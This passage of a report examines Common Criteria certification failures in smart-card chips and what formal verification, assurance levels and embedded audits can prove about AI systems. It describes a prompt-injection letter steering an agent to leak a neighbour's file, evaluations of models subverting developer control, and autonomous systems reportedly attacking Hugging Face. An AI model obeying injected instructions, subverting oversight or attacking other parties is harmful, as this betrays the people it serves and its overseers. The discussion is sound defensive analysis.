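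The most important gap in the evidence is at the highest assurance levels. Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of the comparison because the database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities for them, affecting 23 certificates. The smart card industry doesn't normally report flaws to that database. Since most products at EAL5 and EAL6 are chips and smart cards, the study cannot show whether those levels work. The best public evidence about those levels comes from a few flaws that outside researchers found.

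### Four flaws in certified products

| Flaw | Certified product | Level | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips | EAL5+; EAL4 for a security chip in PCs | Some keys were much easier to work out than they should have been |
| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect smart card | Described only as high | The time needed to sign revealed information about the key |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | STMicroelectronics security chip for PCs | EAL4+ | The same |
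| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5 | EAL6+ for that chip | The same, but measurable only close to the chip |

#### ROCA

The ROCA flaw came from a shortcut that Infineon used to generate RSA keys quickly. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, BSI had certified the software, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. CRoCS, the research group in Brno that discovered the flaw, says in *ROCA* that it had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+.

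A formal model of the kind EAL7 requires would almost certainly not have revealed the flaw. Such a model would represent key generation as an operation that returns a new secret key, and would include the assumption that nobody can guess the key. The flaw made that assumption false. BSI also states in its 2018 report that it did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, so a buyer has to look for that evidence elsewhere.

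ROCA also shows why a buyer needs to know what is inside a product. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent the EU's member states an incident report that named two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and the Estonian government did not learn they were affected until September. Janovsky and colleagues can now link 16 certificates directly to the flaw and have found another 119 that refer to those 16. A search for the product's own name would miss most of these certificates.

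#### Minerva and TPM-Fail

In both cases, the time a device took to create a signature depended on secret data. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) measured this time on security chips in ordinary computers and found that only Nuvoton's chip took constant time for the type of signature in question.

The Minerva card contained a separately certified library with two sets of functions, called secure and fast. The library's public security target stated that the fast functions had no protection against this kind of leak. The card's developers had probably used them by mistake. A composite evaluation, which checks how the parts are combined, should catch such a mistake.

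A formal model that does not represent time cannot reveal either flaw. Such a model might have exposed the mistake with the Minerva card if it had distinguished protected functions from unprotected ones, but EAL7 does not specifically require that distinction.

#### EUCLEAK

EUCLEAK is the hardest case to explain away because the flaw was in the evaluated version, inside the boundary, and in a function that the vendor claimed to protect. In its 2018 report, BSI said that the elliptic-curve library includes countermeasures against this type of leak and that the chip resisted attackers with high attack potential.

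The chip also had a formal model, because EAL6 requires one. The model covered memory access and the protection of data moving inside the chip, but not the cryptographic operations. The additional formal descriptions at EAL7 would not have helped, because they cover interfaces and the high-level design and need not specify how long a calculation takes. To rule out the flaw, Infineon would have had to prove that the code's running time did not depend on the secret.

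Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips and library between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, and none of them led to a fix. These were not all independent searches. A laboratory can reuse earlier results, so an old part can pass many evaluations without anyone examining it again. In 2018, for example, the laboratory reused results from the 2015 evaluation and concentrated on a newly added library for a different kind of encryption.

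The laboratories may also have applied the rules correctly. Roche needed two years to find the flaw and develop the attack. On the general table for attack potential, more than six months of work (19 points) by an expert (6) is enough to give 25 points, which is beyond High. Smart card evaluators use another table, but a chip could plausibly contain this flaw and still meet AVA_VAN.5. But the evaluators could read the source code and Roche could not, so they should have needed less time. Now that the attack is public, the same flaw would get a lower score.

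The flaw is serious for a device that holds valuable keys, but how much it matters in practice depends on how the device is used. An attacker needs the device, expensive equipment and technical skill. NinjaLab, Roche's company, still recommends using an affected YubiKey over using no such device, because a YubiKey's main purpose is to stop criminals who trick people into entering passwords on fake websites.

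### Nine ways an evaluation fails

The four flaws show where evaluations missed something, but not what happened inside the laboratory. Patel's taxonomy starts there and lists nine types of failure in roughly the order they arise. The right-hand column of the table adds what a buyer can still find out after the certificate is issued.

| Subject | What goes wrong | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
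| Scope | The boundary is too wide, too narrow or hollowed out by delegation | The security target shows it |
| Protection profile | The product cannot do what the profile requires | Little, because the vendor normally has to fix this first |
| Requirements | The product behaves differently from the claim | Amendments in the revision history; a buyer can also repeat published tests |
| Evidence | Documents and test records do not support the verdict | Nothing, because the records are confidential |
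| Cryptography | Certificates for algorithms do not match the product, or nobody can show where its random numbers come from | Part of it, by comparing version numbers |
| Functional tests | Evaluators test less where testing is difficult | Almost nothing |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | The AVA_VAN component |
| User guidance | The instructions do not lead to the certified configuration | A buyer can follow them on a new device |
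| Changes after certification | The product or its settings move away from what the laboratory examined | A buyer can compare versions and settings |

A certificate doesn't show whether some functions were tested less thoroughly than others. When a network device acts as a server, the evaluator's computer starts each connection and can vary it freely. When the device acts as a client, it starts the connection itself, and some products give the evaluator hardly any control over how. Both tests end in the same "pass", though the evaluators may have tried far fewer cases in the client test.

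Patel included a type of failure only if it occurred across several vendors and product types, if it affected an identifiable step of the evaluation methodology, and if a product team could have prevented it. Two of the nine types, the limits of vulnerability analysis and changes after certification, fit the last condition poorly. Patel attributes both to the way Common Criteria works and says that vendors can only reduce them.

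The taxonomy draws partly on Patel's work at one American laboratory from 2019 to 2021, which was mostly testing cryptographic functions, collecting evidence and checking guidance. The rest comes from public documents and earlier research. Confidentiality prevented Patel from describing particular clients, so for four types of failure, including uneven testing, the public record serves only to support what Patel learned in the laboratory. Of the subjects covered, Patel has the least experience with vulnerability analysis. Patel makes no claim about how often any failure occurs. The taxonomy is most useful as a list of questions to ask, particularly about network products certified in the United States.

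### Who pays the laboratory

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria argued in 2009 that the main weakness of certification is economic, an argument that Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson developed in 2012. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but the buyer suffers if the evaluation is poor. The buyer cannot see how thorough the evaluation was, so a vendor gains little by paying for a better one. A laboratory that finds many problems makes the evaluation slower and more expensive, and the vendor may choose another laboratory next time.

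The main example is a certified device on which shoppers enter the PIN for a payment card. Researchers defeated it by pushing a paperclip through a small hole in the case. The people who relied on the certificate could not see the certification report.

The schemes require laboratories to be accredited, and the certification body reviews their work. BSI says it monitors every evaluation so that laboratories use the same procedures, interpretations and ratings. A laboratory that openly did less work than required would risk losing its accreditation, and with it all its certification business.

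These controls probably work better against careless evaluations than against shallow ones. A certifier can see that a laboratory skipped a required step, but will find it much harder to judge a search for unknown vulnerabilities that found nothing, because the report may look similar whether the evaluators were highly skilled or only did what was required. Patel argues that evaluators have the most discretion in vulnerability analysis, so commercial pressure can influence that part most. Detailed test instructions, like those in US profiles, reduce discretion in the functional tests but do not solve the problem in vulnerability analysis.

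Janovsky and colleagues agree that laboratories have a conflict of interest, and add that outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation because the methods and results are confidential. They recommend open tests. Their program extracts the laboratories' names from the documents, so researchers could check whether products evaluated by some laboratories later turn out to have more flaws, but the study doesn't do this. The effect of the conflict of interest on actual certificates remains unmeasured.

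EUCLEAK is weak evidence for the economic argument because a specialist took so long to find the flaw that a laboratory might have missed it even without commercial pressure. The PIN device is a better example because the attack was so cheap.

### The date of the certificate

BSI's 2018 report says that the certificate confirms the chip's assurance "at the date of certification". BSI limits the certificate to five years because attack methods improve. It recommends reassessing the chip regularly, for example every year, if other companies build on it or a user's risk management needs current results. A four-year-old certificate with no reassessment is therefore still valid, but it may be poor evidence that the chip resists current attacks.

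A certificate that ends early is harder to interpret. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of the products they covered had a published vulnerability. The public lists do not give the reason a certificate ended early, so the buyer has to ask the vendor or the certification body.

### Patches and assurance maintenance

As with the NetScaler gateway, an operator who installs a security patch may no longer be running the certified version, but one who waits stays exposed to an attack that may already be public. Patel describes fleets in which only the unpatched, vulnerable devices are still certified.

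Assurance continuity, the schemes' procedure for products that change, is meant to shorten the wait. It takes three forms:

- Maintenance: for a minor change, the vendor explains the effect on security in an impact analysis report. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation.
- Recertification: for a larger change, the laboratory evaluates the new version and can reuse earlier results for parts that have stayed the same.
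- Reassessment: the product has not changed, but the laboratory checks it against newer attacks.

Buyers should distinguish maintenance from reassessment. Maintenance concerns the effect of a change, so a recent maintenance report does not mean that anyone has looked for new weaknesses in the rest of the product. The chips and library affected by EUCLEAK went through almost 30 maintenance procedures without anyone finding the flaw.

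Maintenance reports can also be a poor source of information about patches. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 that followed the publication of a vulnerability in a certified product. In one case the vulnerable feature apparently stayed in the product, and the vendor changed the guidance to keep it switched off. Another vendor used maintenance to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in the confidential impact analysis.

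EUCLEAK shows how long the gap can last for a product at a high assurance level. Roche reported the flaw to Infineon in April 2024, and Infineon had a tested patch by late July. When Roche published the research in September, the patched library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, as far as NinjaLab knew. BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A BSI spokesperson told the news site that some affected products could receive updates, while the owners of others might have to manage the risk another way.

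Most operators should install a security patch even if the patched version is not certified. A certificate is evidence that a product resists certain attacks, but a published flaw in a function the certificate covers is stronger evidence that the product does not. An operator whose rules require a certified version can ask the responsible authority for an exception and limit access to the product while waiting for an answer.

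How the vendor will handle security patches is easier to settle before buying. The contract can require the vendor to apply for maintenance or recertification within a fixed time after each patch. The buyer can also check the certificate for ALC_FLR, which covers flaw remediation, since no assurance level includes it.

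## Which parts of an AI system can be specified and proved

An AI product is mostly ordinary hardware and software, with a learned model inside it. How deeply a laboratory can evaluate the product depends on which of these parts the vendor includes in the evaluation boundary.

Suppose a ministry wants an AI agent to answer letters from the public. A language model reads each letter, looks up the sender's case file, drafts a reply and emails it. The model is a neural network, so its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

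| Part | A claim the vendor could make | Prospects for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and kernel | Programs on the server cannot read each other's memory | Good for the kernel, weaker for the graphics processors |
| Inference software | It computes the function that the weights define, and keeps users apart | Good, if the vendor specifies the rounding |
| Access control around the weights | The weights can leave only through the model's answers, up to a daily limit | Good |
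| The agent's permissions | Data from one person's case goes to nobody else | Good, whatever the model does |
| Learned model | Its replies are correct and harmless | None at present |

### The parts around the model

The seL4 proofs already establish the first claim for a kernel. Language models run on graphics processors, which have their own firmware, but the kernel proof still applies if other hardware limits the memory those processors can reach. However, the letters and the weights sit in the graphics processor's own memory. The vendor has to assume that the processor keeps them separate from other jobs, and the laboratory can only test that assumption.

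The inference software, which runs the model, has an unusually clear specification. It should compute the mathematical function f_W defined by the model's weights W. The main difficulty is rounding, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and programs for graphics processors often reorder additions to save time. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the next numbers after 256 are 258 and 260, so (256 + 1) + 1 rounds to 256 at each step, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

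*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports this problem in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two algebraically equivalent versions of the model at first seemed to differ a lot, but only because 16-bit arithmetic had rounded them differently. A vendor would have to fix the order of the operations or prove a limit on the total rounding error.

The claim about keeping users apart is a form of noninterference. Many inference servers store the processed beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning run faster. If users share this store, one user can guess a text, send it, and learn from the response time whether someone else has sent the same text. A formal model without a clock would miss this leak, just as it would miss a timing leak in the one-way device.

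Every answer depends on the weights, so noninterference cannot hold for them. The vendor can instead prove the weaker property that only the inference software can read the weights and only a limited volume of data can leave the server. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. If at most a gigabyte can leave each day, a thief who has taken over the server needs about 1,000 days to send them all out. These restrictions do not stop a competitor from training another model on the answers.

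#### A proof that does not depend on the model

The agent's permissions are the best candidate for formal proof. The vendor puts a small program, the gate, between the model and everything the model can act on. Each letter starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The gate stores one value c, the case that the session has opened, and at the start c is empty. The model can make two kinds of request:

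- open(k): if c is empty, the gate opens case k and sets c = k. Otherwise it refuses.
- send(a, m): if c is a case and a is the address on file for that case, the gate sends message m to a. Otherwise it refuses.

The property to prove is that data from a case goes only to the address on file for that case. Once c has a value, no request changes it, so a session can read at most one case, k. The gate sends messages only to the address on file for c, and c is k, so the property holds for every sequence of requests.

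The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it remains valid after retraining. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a letter telling the agent to send them a neighbour's file. If the model obeys and opens the neighbour's case, it can then write only to the neighbour. The proof does assume that the inference software keeps sessions separate and that the addresses on file are correct.

The gate cannot check whether a reply is true. It would deliver a correctly addressed message even if the agent had promised the recipient a pension they are not entitled to.

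Researchers are pursuing guarantees of this kind. *Containment Verification* (2026) is subtitled "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", meaning guarantees that hold whether or not a model's aims match the intended ones. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* uses the proof checker Lean to verify the deterministic computations around a language model. It sorts the remaining assumptions by type, with one category for anything a model or person supplies. An evaluator could use the sorted assumptions like the list of hypotheses that accompanies a security policy model.

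### Where the level 7 chain breaks for the learned model

The chain for EAL7 starts with functional requirements. In an evaluation against a protection profile, these work as lists of items, such as encryption algorithms, that an evaluator tests one at a time. Patel points out that a learned component has nothing comparable to list. It characteristically fails on adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to cause a mistake, and in situations unlike its training data. Evaluators have to discover these failures because nobody can specify them in advance. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement should assert even for a classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories.

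The vendor of the letter-answering agent would want to claim that the agent's replies are correct. The formal model would then need a mathematical definition of a correct reply to any letter, and no such definition exists.

In one sense a complete formal specification already exists, because f_W gives the model's output for every input. The vendor could submit f_W as the functional specification, the design and the implementation. The correspondence proofs would then be trivial but useless, because the vendor would still have to prove, at the top of the chain, that the specification meets the security objectives. Nobody knows how to prove that from a list of a trillion numbers.

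The design of a neural network fails at EAL7 for a different reason. The vendor has to describe what every module does, but training determines what a network's layers and other components do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training, usually by observing the components as the network processes particular inputs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such descriptions of a model's components are. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated names. Attention heads are components that select which words to draw on. The researchers took 60 sentences with a repeated name and slightly shifted the numbers that represent the words. They could certify that the head's attention stayed on the same word in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence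 for the other. A vendor that described both heads as detectors of repeated names would have documented the second one badly, even though the description came from real observations.

A vendor could make the network easier to analyse, just as vendors at EAL6 and EAL7 simplify their code. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* replaced all 25 of its model's normalisation steps, which are awkward for proof tools, with fixed linear operations. The model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 0.0087, which suggests that a simpler architecture need not be much less accurate. But a vendor would still have to say what each part of the simpler network is for, because the mapping requirement, ADV_IMP.2, covers the entire implementation.

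Retraining can change every weight, so the vendor cannot limit the impact analysis to a few altered files. Many models also run only on the vendor's servers, where the vendor may replace them at any time. Patel mentions two responses, both of which weaken what a certificate now means. The scheme could certify the process that produces each version and examine samples, or it could certify a small, stable core, for which the gate would be a good choice, and accept that the rest will change.

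### What neural-network verification can prove

Researchers can prove some properties of a trained network without explaining how it works. The one they study most is local robustness. Take a classifier that gives each class j a score f_j(x) for an image x, and suppose it assigns a particular image x₀ to the correct class c. It is robust around x₀ if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

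Here i indexes the pixel values. Changing any number of them by at most ε each then cannot alter the classification.

#### Bounds and branching

Verification tools combine two techniques, bound propagation and branching. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe both, and a very small network is enough to illustrate them. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). ReLU(z) is z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct class beats the other by

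m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network is robust if m is always positive.

The kind of bound propagation that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too weak to settle the question, because it doesn't account for the two neurons being unable to both output 1.

Branching solves this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so m = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x < 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and m is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the tool has proved the property.

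Branching is unnecessary here if the tool propagates linear bounds instead of intervals. Over the whole range of x, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, x cancels out and the sum is at most 1, so m is at least 0.5. This works because linear bounds express both neurons in terms of the same input, while intervals discard that dependence.

Larger networks need both branching and linear bounds. With 50 neurons that may be on or off, branching can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. The linear bounds settle many cases early, and graphics processors process thousands of the rest at once. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. A tool that runs out of time reports the result as unknown.

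#### The 2026 competition

Neural network verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

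| Task of the network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Planning flows in a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Recognising malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Classifying photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
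| Generating road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. When researchers first tried it, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. The last row shows that difficulty depends on more than the number of weights, since a large network is manageable if only five inputs vary.

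The overall score of 94% is hard to interpret because the competitors propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count. Some of the properties are also very narrow. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the winner solved 99 of 100 problems, but each problem was to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One benchmark uses image classifiers that its proposer trained for provable robustness. With a very small ε of 2/255 of the brightness range, one of them classifies 84% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 66% as both correct and robust. With an ε of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design fall to 57% and 35%. The proposer selected 60 problems from these classifiers, 36 of them deliberately hard, and the winner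 solved 38 of the 60.

#### Whether to trust the tools

An evaluator would also have to ask whether the tools are reliable. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The tool Agate had 955 such cases, partly because of a late programming error. The winner had only one, but a laboratory would still want to investigate it because the Common Criteria methodology rules out proof tools with a known soundness bug.

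One remedy, which the organisers name as a long-term goal, is for the tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Such proofs would also make AI-written tools easier to accept. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved problems and no recorded errors.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues therefore run each counterexample through a fixed version of standard software, and they concede that borderline cases may give different results elsewhere. For a certified product, the vendor would have to show that rounding on its hardware cannot reverse a proven result.

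### From these networks to language models

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The gap is much wider for transformers, the architecture language models use. The competition's two image transformers have at most 76,000 weights and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

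Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger neural networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors in two ways. One halved the memory each processor needed but made the bounds for a deeper network too loose by several hundred. The other left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. More processors will therefore help, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

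Zhang and colleagues have gone furthest with a real language model. Their method certifies that GPT-2's choice of next word stays the same under small changes to its input, and they describe it as the first end-to-end verification at the scale of 124 million weights. For a version with 355 million weights, they checked only whether the focus of attention heads stays the same. They could certify this in 41% of cases, although attacks had failed to change the focus in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

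The method uses a linear approximation of the network and needs a limit on the approximation's error. For the end-to-end results, the team estimates this limit from samples and adds a safety margin, so an evaluator would have to list the estimate as an unproven hypothesis. The team also derives a mathematically certain limit, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

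Second, the proof doesn't cover any other text, even one that differs by a single word. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. The team varied those numbers by only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, which is too little to produce another sentence.

The property that a buyer would want is also hard to state. For an image, "almost the same picture" has a reasonable mathematical definition. For text, the natural counterpart is "a sentence with the same meaning", but according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve meaning. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, therefore come without provable guarantees. The paper predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties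 of models with billions of weights.

One competition benchmark avoids part of the problem by verifying a small filter. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights decides, for example, whether somebody is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark defines a box around the points produced by many rewordings, and the task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A vendor could use such a filter to screen a larger model's inputs. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and an attacker can look for a wording whose numbers fall outside the box.

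### Guaranteed safe AI

Local robustness concerns a network's output, whereas the ministry cares about what happens in the world afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods aimed at those consequences. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its environment
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen there
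- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof or a probability. For a system S, a world model M and a specification φ, it could take the form

Pr(φ holds when S acts in M) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk that people are willing to accept. The developers can also require this for a whole set of world models if they don't know which is right.

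A Common Criteria security target describes the product's environment as a list of assumptions, such as a locked server room. Dalrymple and colleagues want to model the environment formally, so that the proof can also cover events outside the product.

The drone benchmark in VNN-COMP is a small-scale example. A small network that approximates the drone's motion serves as the world model. The specification requires that a function of the drone's state, which roughly measures its distance from stable flight, keep decreasing. The verifiers proved this for 68 of 80 regions of states and found counterexamples for the other 12.

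#### Objections about modelling the world

The most basic objection is that a proof applies only to the model, and nobody can prove that the model matches the world. The drone proof does not apply in a wind that the small network does not represent. Andrew Dickson, who made this criticism in 2024, added that the most feared dangers from AI involve systems far too complicated to model. For example, proving that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is harmless would require modeling its effects on the human body. Prediction also requires accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which keep changing.

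Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that the world model need not be complete, and that the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Where knowledge is lacking, the model should, as a precaution, allow more outcomes than can occur. For the drone, it could allow any wind up to a certain speed. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler system when they differ. Engineers already use this approach in some aircraft and robots.

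These replies are convincing for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, but much less so for a general-purpose agent. A cautious model of the ministry's correspondence would have to include the possibility that the recipient of an email does anything with it, so no verifier could prove that the email causes no harm. The vendor would have to choose a weaker specification, such as "data from one case goes to nobody else", which it could prove with the gate alone. For agents like this one, guaranteed safe AI may only mean proving properties of their permissions.

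#### Progress since 2024

The verifier has improved most. AI can now write long machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, and the competition's tools handle small control networks routinely.

World models have advanced less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Even the benchmark for power grids simplifies the physics. It checks whether a network's plans respect the limits on lines, generators and voltages when demand varies, but the variations it uses don't exactly match physical laws.

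The *Singapore Consensus* also describes a way to avoid verifying a network. An AI system could turn part of what it has learned into an ordinary program and prove that program correct. This would work for steering a rocket, because a physicist can write down the rules, but not for recognising one's mother, which people do easily without being able to reduce it to rules. For the ministry, AI could write a verified program to calculate a pension, but a learned model would still be needed to interpret the letter.

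### Common Criteria work on AI components

Products with learned components already go through Common Criteria evaluation. An international technical community has written a protection profile module for unlocking phones by fingerprint or face, and face recognition now normally relies on neural networks. The module uses error rates to address Patel's question about what to assert. The vendor states how often the phone may accept a stranger and how often it may reject its owner.

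A tester can check such a requirement without explaining how the network works. If a phone rejects 30,000 independent strangers in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than about one in 10,000. But this applies only to strangers who resemble those in the test, not to an attacker with a photograph or a moulded fingerprint. A vendor can therefore also claim that the phone detects such fakes, and the laboratory then tries to fool it.

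This approach would work poorly for the letter-answering agent. People can disagree about whether a reply is correct, whereas a face either belongs to the phone's owner or doesn't. Attackers can also word their letters however they like, so the agent's results on typical letters would be a poor guide to how it handles malicious ones.

The other work is at an earlier stage, including ISO/IEC 25959, on scoring attacks on deep learning, and the ISO working group's study of the target of evaluation. Patel mentions early research on keeping certification evidence up to date as a learned system changes, but considers what to claim still an open question. There appears to be no protection profile for language models and no certificate covering their behavior.

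A vendor could still have the ministry's agent certified today by limiting its claims to the gate, the login and the audit log. The certificate would be legitimate, and the evidence for the gate could be strong, but it would name an AI product whose model's replies no laboratory had examined. A buyer should therefore check whether the security target contains any functional requirement for the model's output. If it doesn't, the ministry has to judge the quality of the replies by other means.

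## How to design assurance levels for AI

One way to judge the model behind the ministry's letters is to have outsiders examine the company that trained it. Several proposals and pilots in 2026 do this, and their designers face choices the Common Criteria settled long ago. Someone has to write down a claim, decide how deeply outsiders may check it, choose and pay those outsiders, publish a result, and say when it stops being valid.

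### Levels for audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies, meaning those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. Auditors use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims, and they take less on trust at higher levels.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
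|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface; a few internal documents | Most of the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the system's internal workings, test logs, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | That their samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
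| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

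A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

Suppose a company claims that it tests every model for the ability to assist cyberattacks before releasing it. At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests on one model and read the company's policy. At AAL-2, they also rerun a sample of the company's tests, check the release records to see whether staff followed the policy, and verify that customers are using the same model the auditors tested. At AAL-3, they track the company's use of computing power, so they would probably notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 adds physical checks of the hardware, in case the company has falsified its records.

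AAL-3 and AAL-4 treat the company as a possible adversary. The Common Criteria grade resistance to outside attackers but have no comparable scale for a vendor that tries to deceive the laboratory. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China, since neither government would rely on the other's word.

The AALs also differ in what they cover. An evaluation assurance level applies to one version of one product, within a boundary the vendor draws. An AAL-1 audit is similarly narrow, but at AAL-3 auditors presume that everything the company does is in scope, including models that only its staff use.

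Brundage and colleagues define their AI assurance levels much less exactly than the Common Criteria defines its own, and they call them preliminary sketches. EAL4 is a list of 24 numbered components, while AAL-2 is about a page of description, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether an audit had reached AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

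### What evaluators can see today

Until recently, outside evaluators were usually given access to a model through its API shortly before release. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving such access. The six METR employees work with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements vary, as three of them show.

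| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Described as employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, safety case documents |
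| Company's influence on the report | Can require redactions but cannot veto conclusions | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Evaluators may explain how the limits affected them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The terms for Apollo Research come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own terms and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics also complained of limited access across the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new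 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Transluce's pilot is an AAL-1 audit with some material from AAL-2, such as the safety case documents. Apollo Research comes closer to AAL-2, although its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. METR's access at Anthropic may go beyond AAL-2. None of the three qualifies as AAL-3, which requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports.

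#### What the public can see

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

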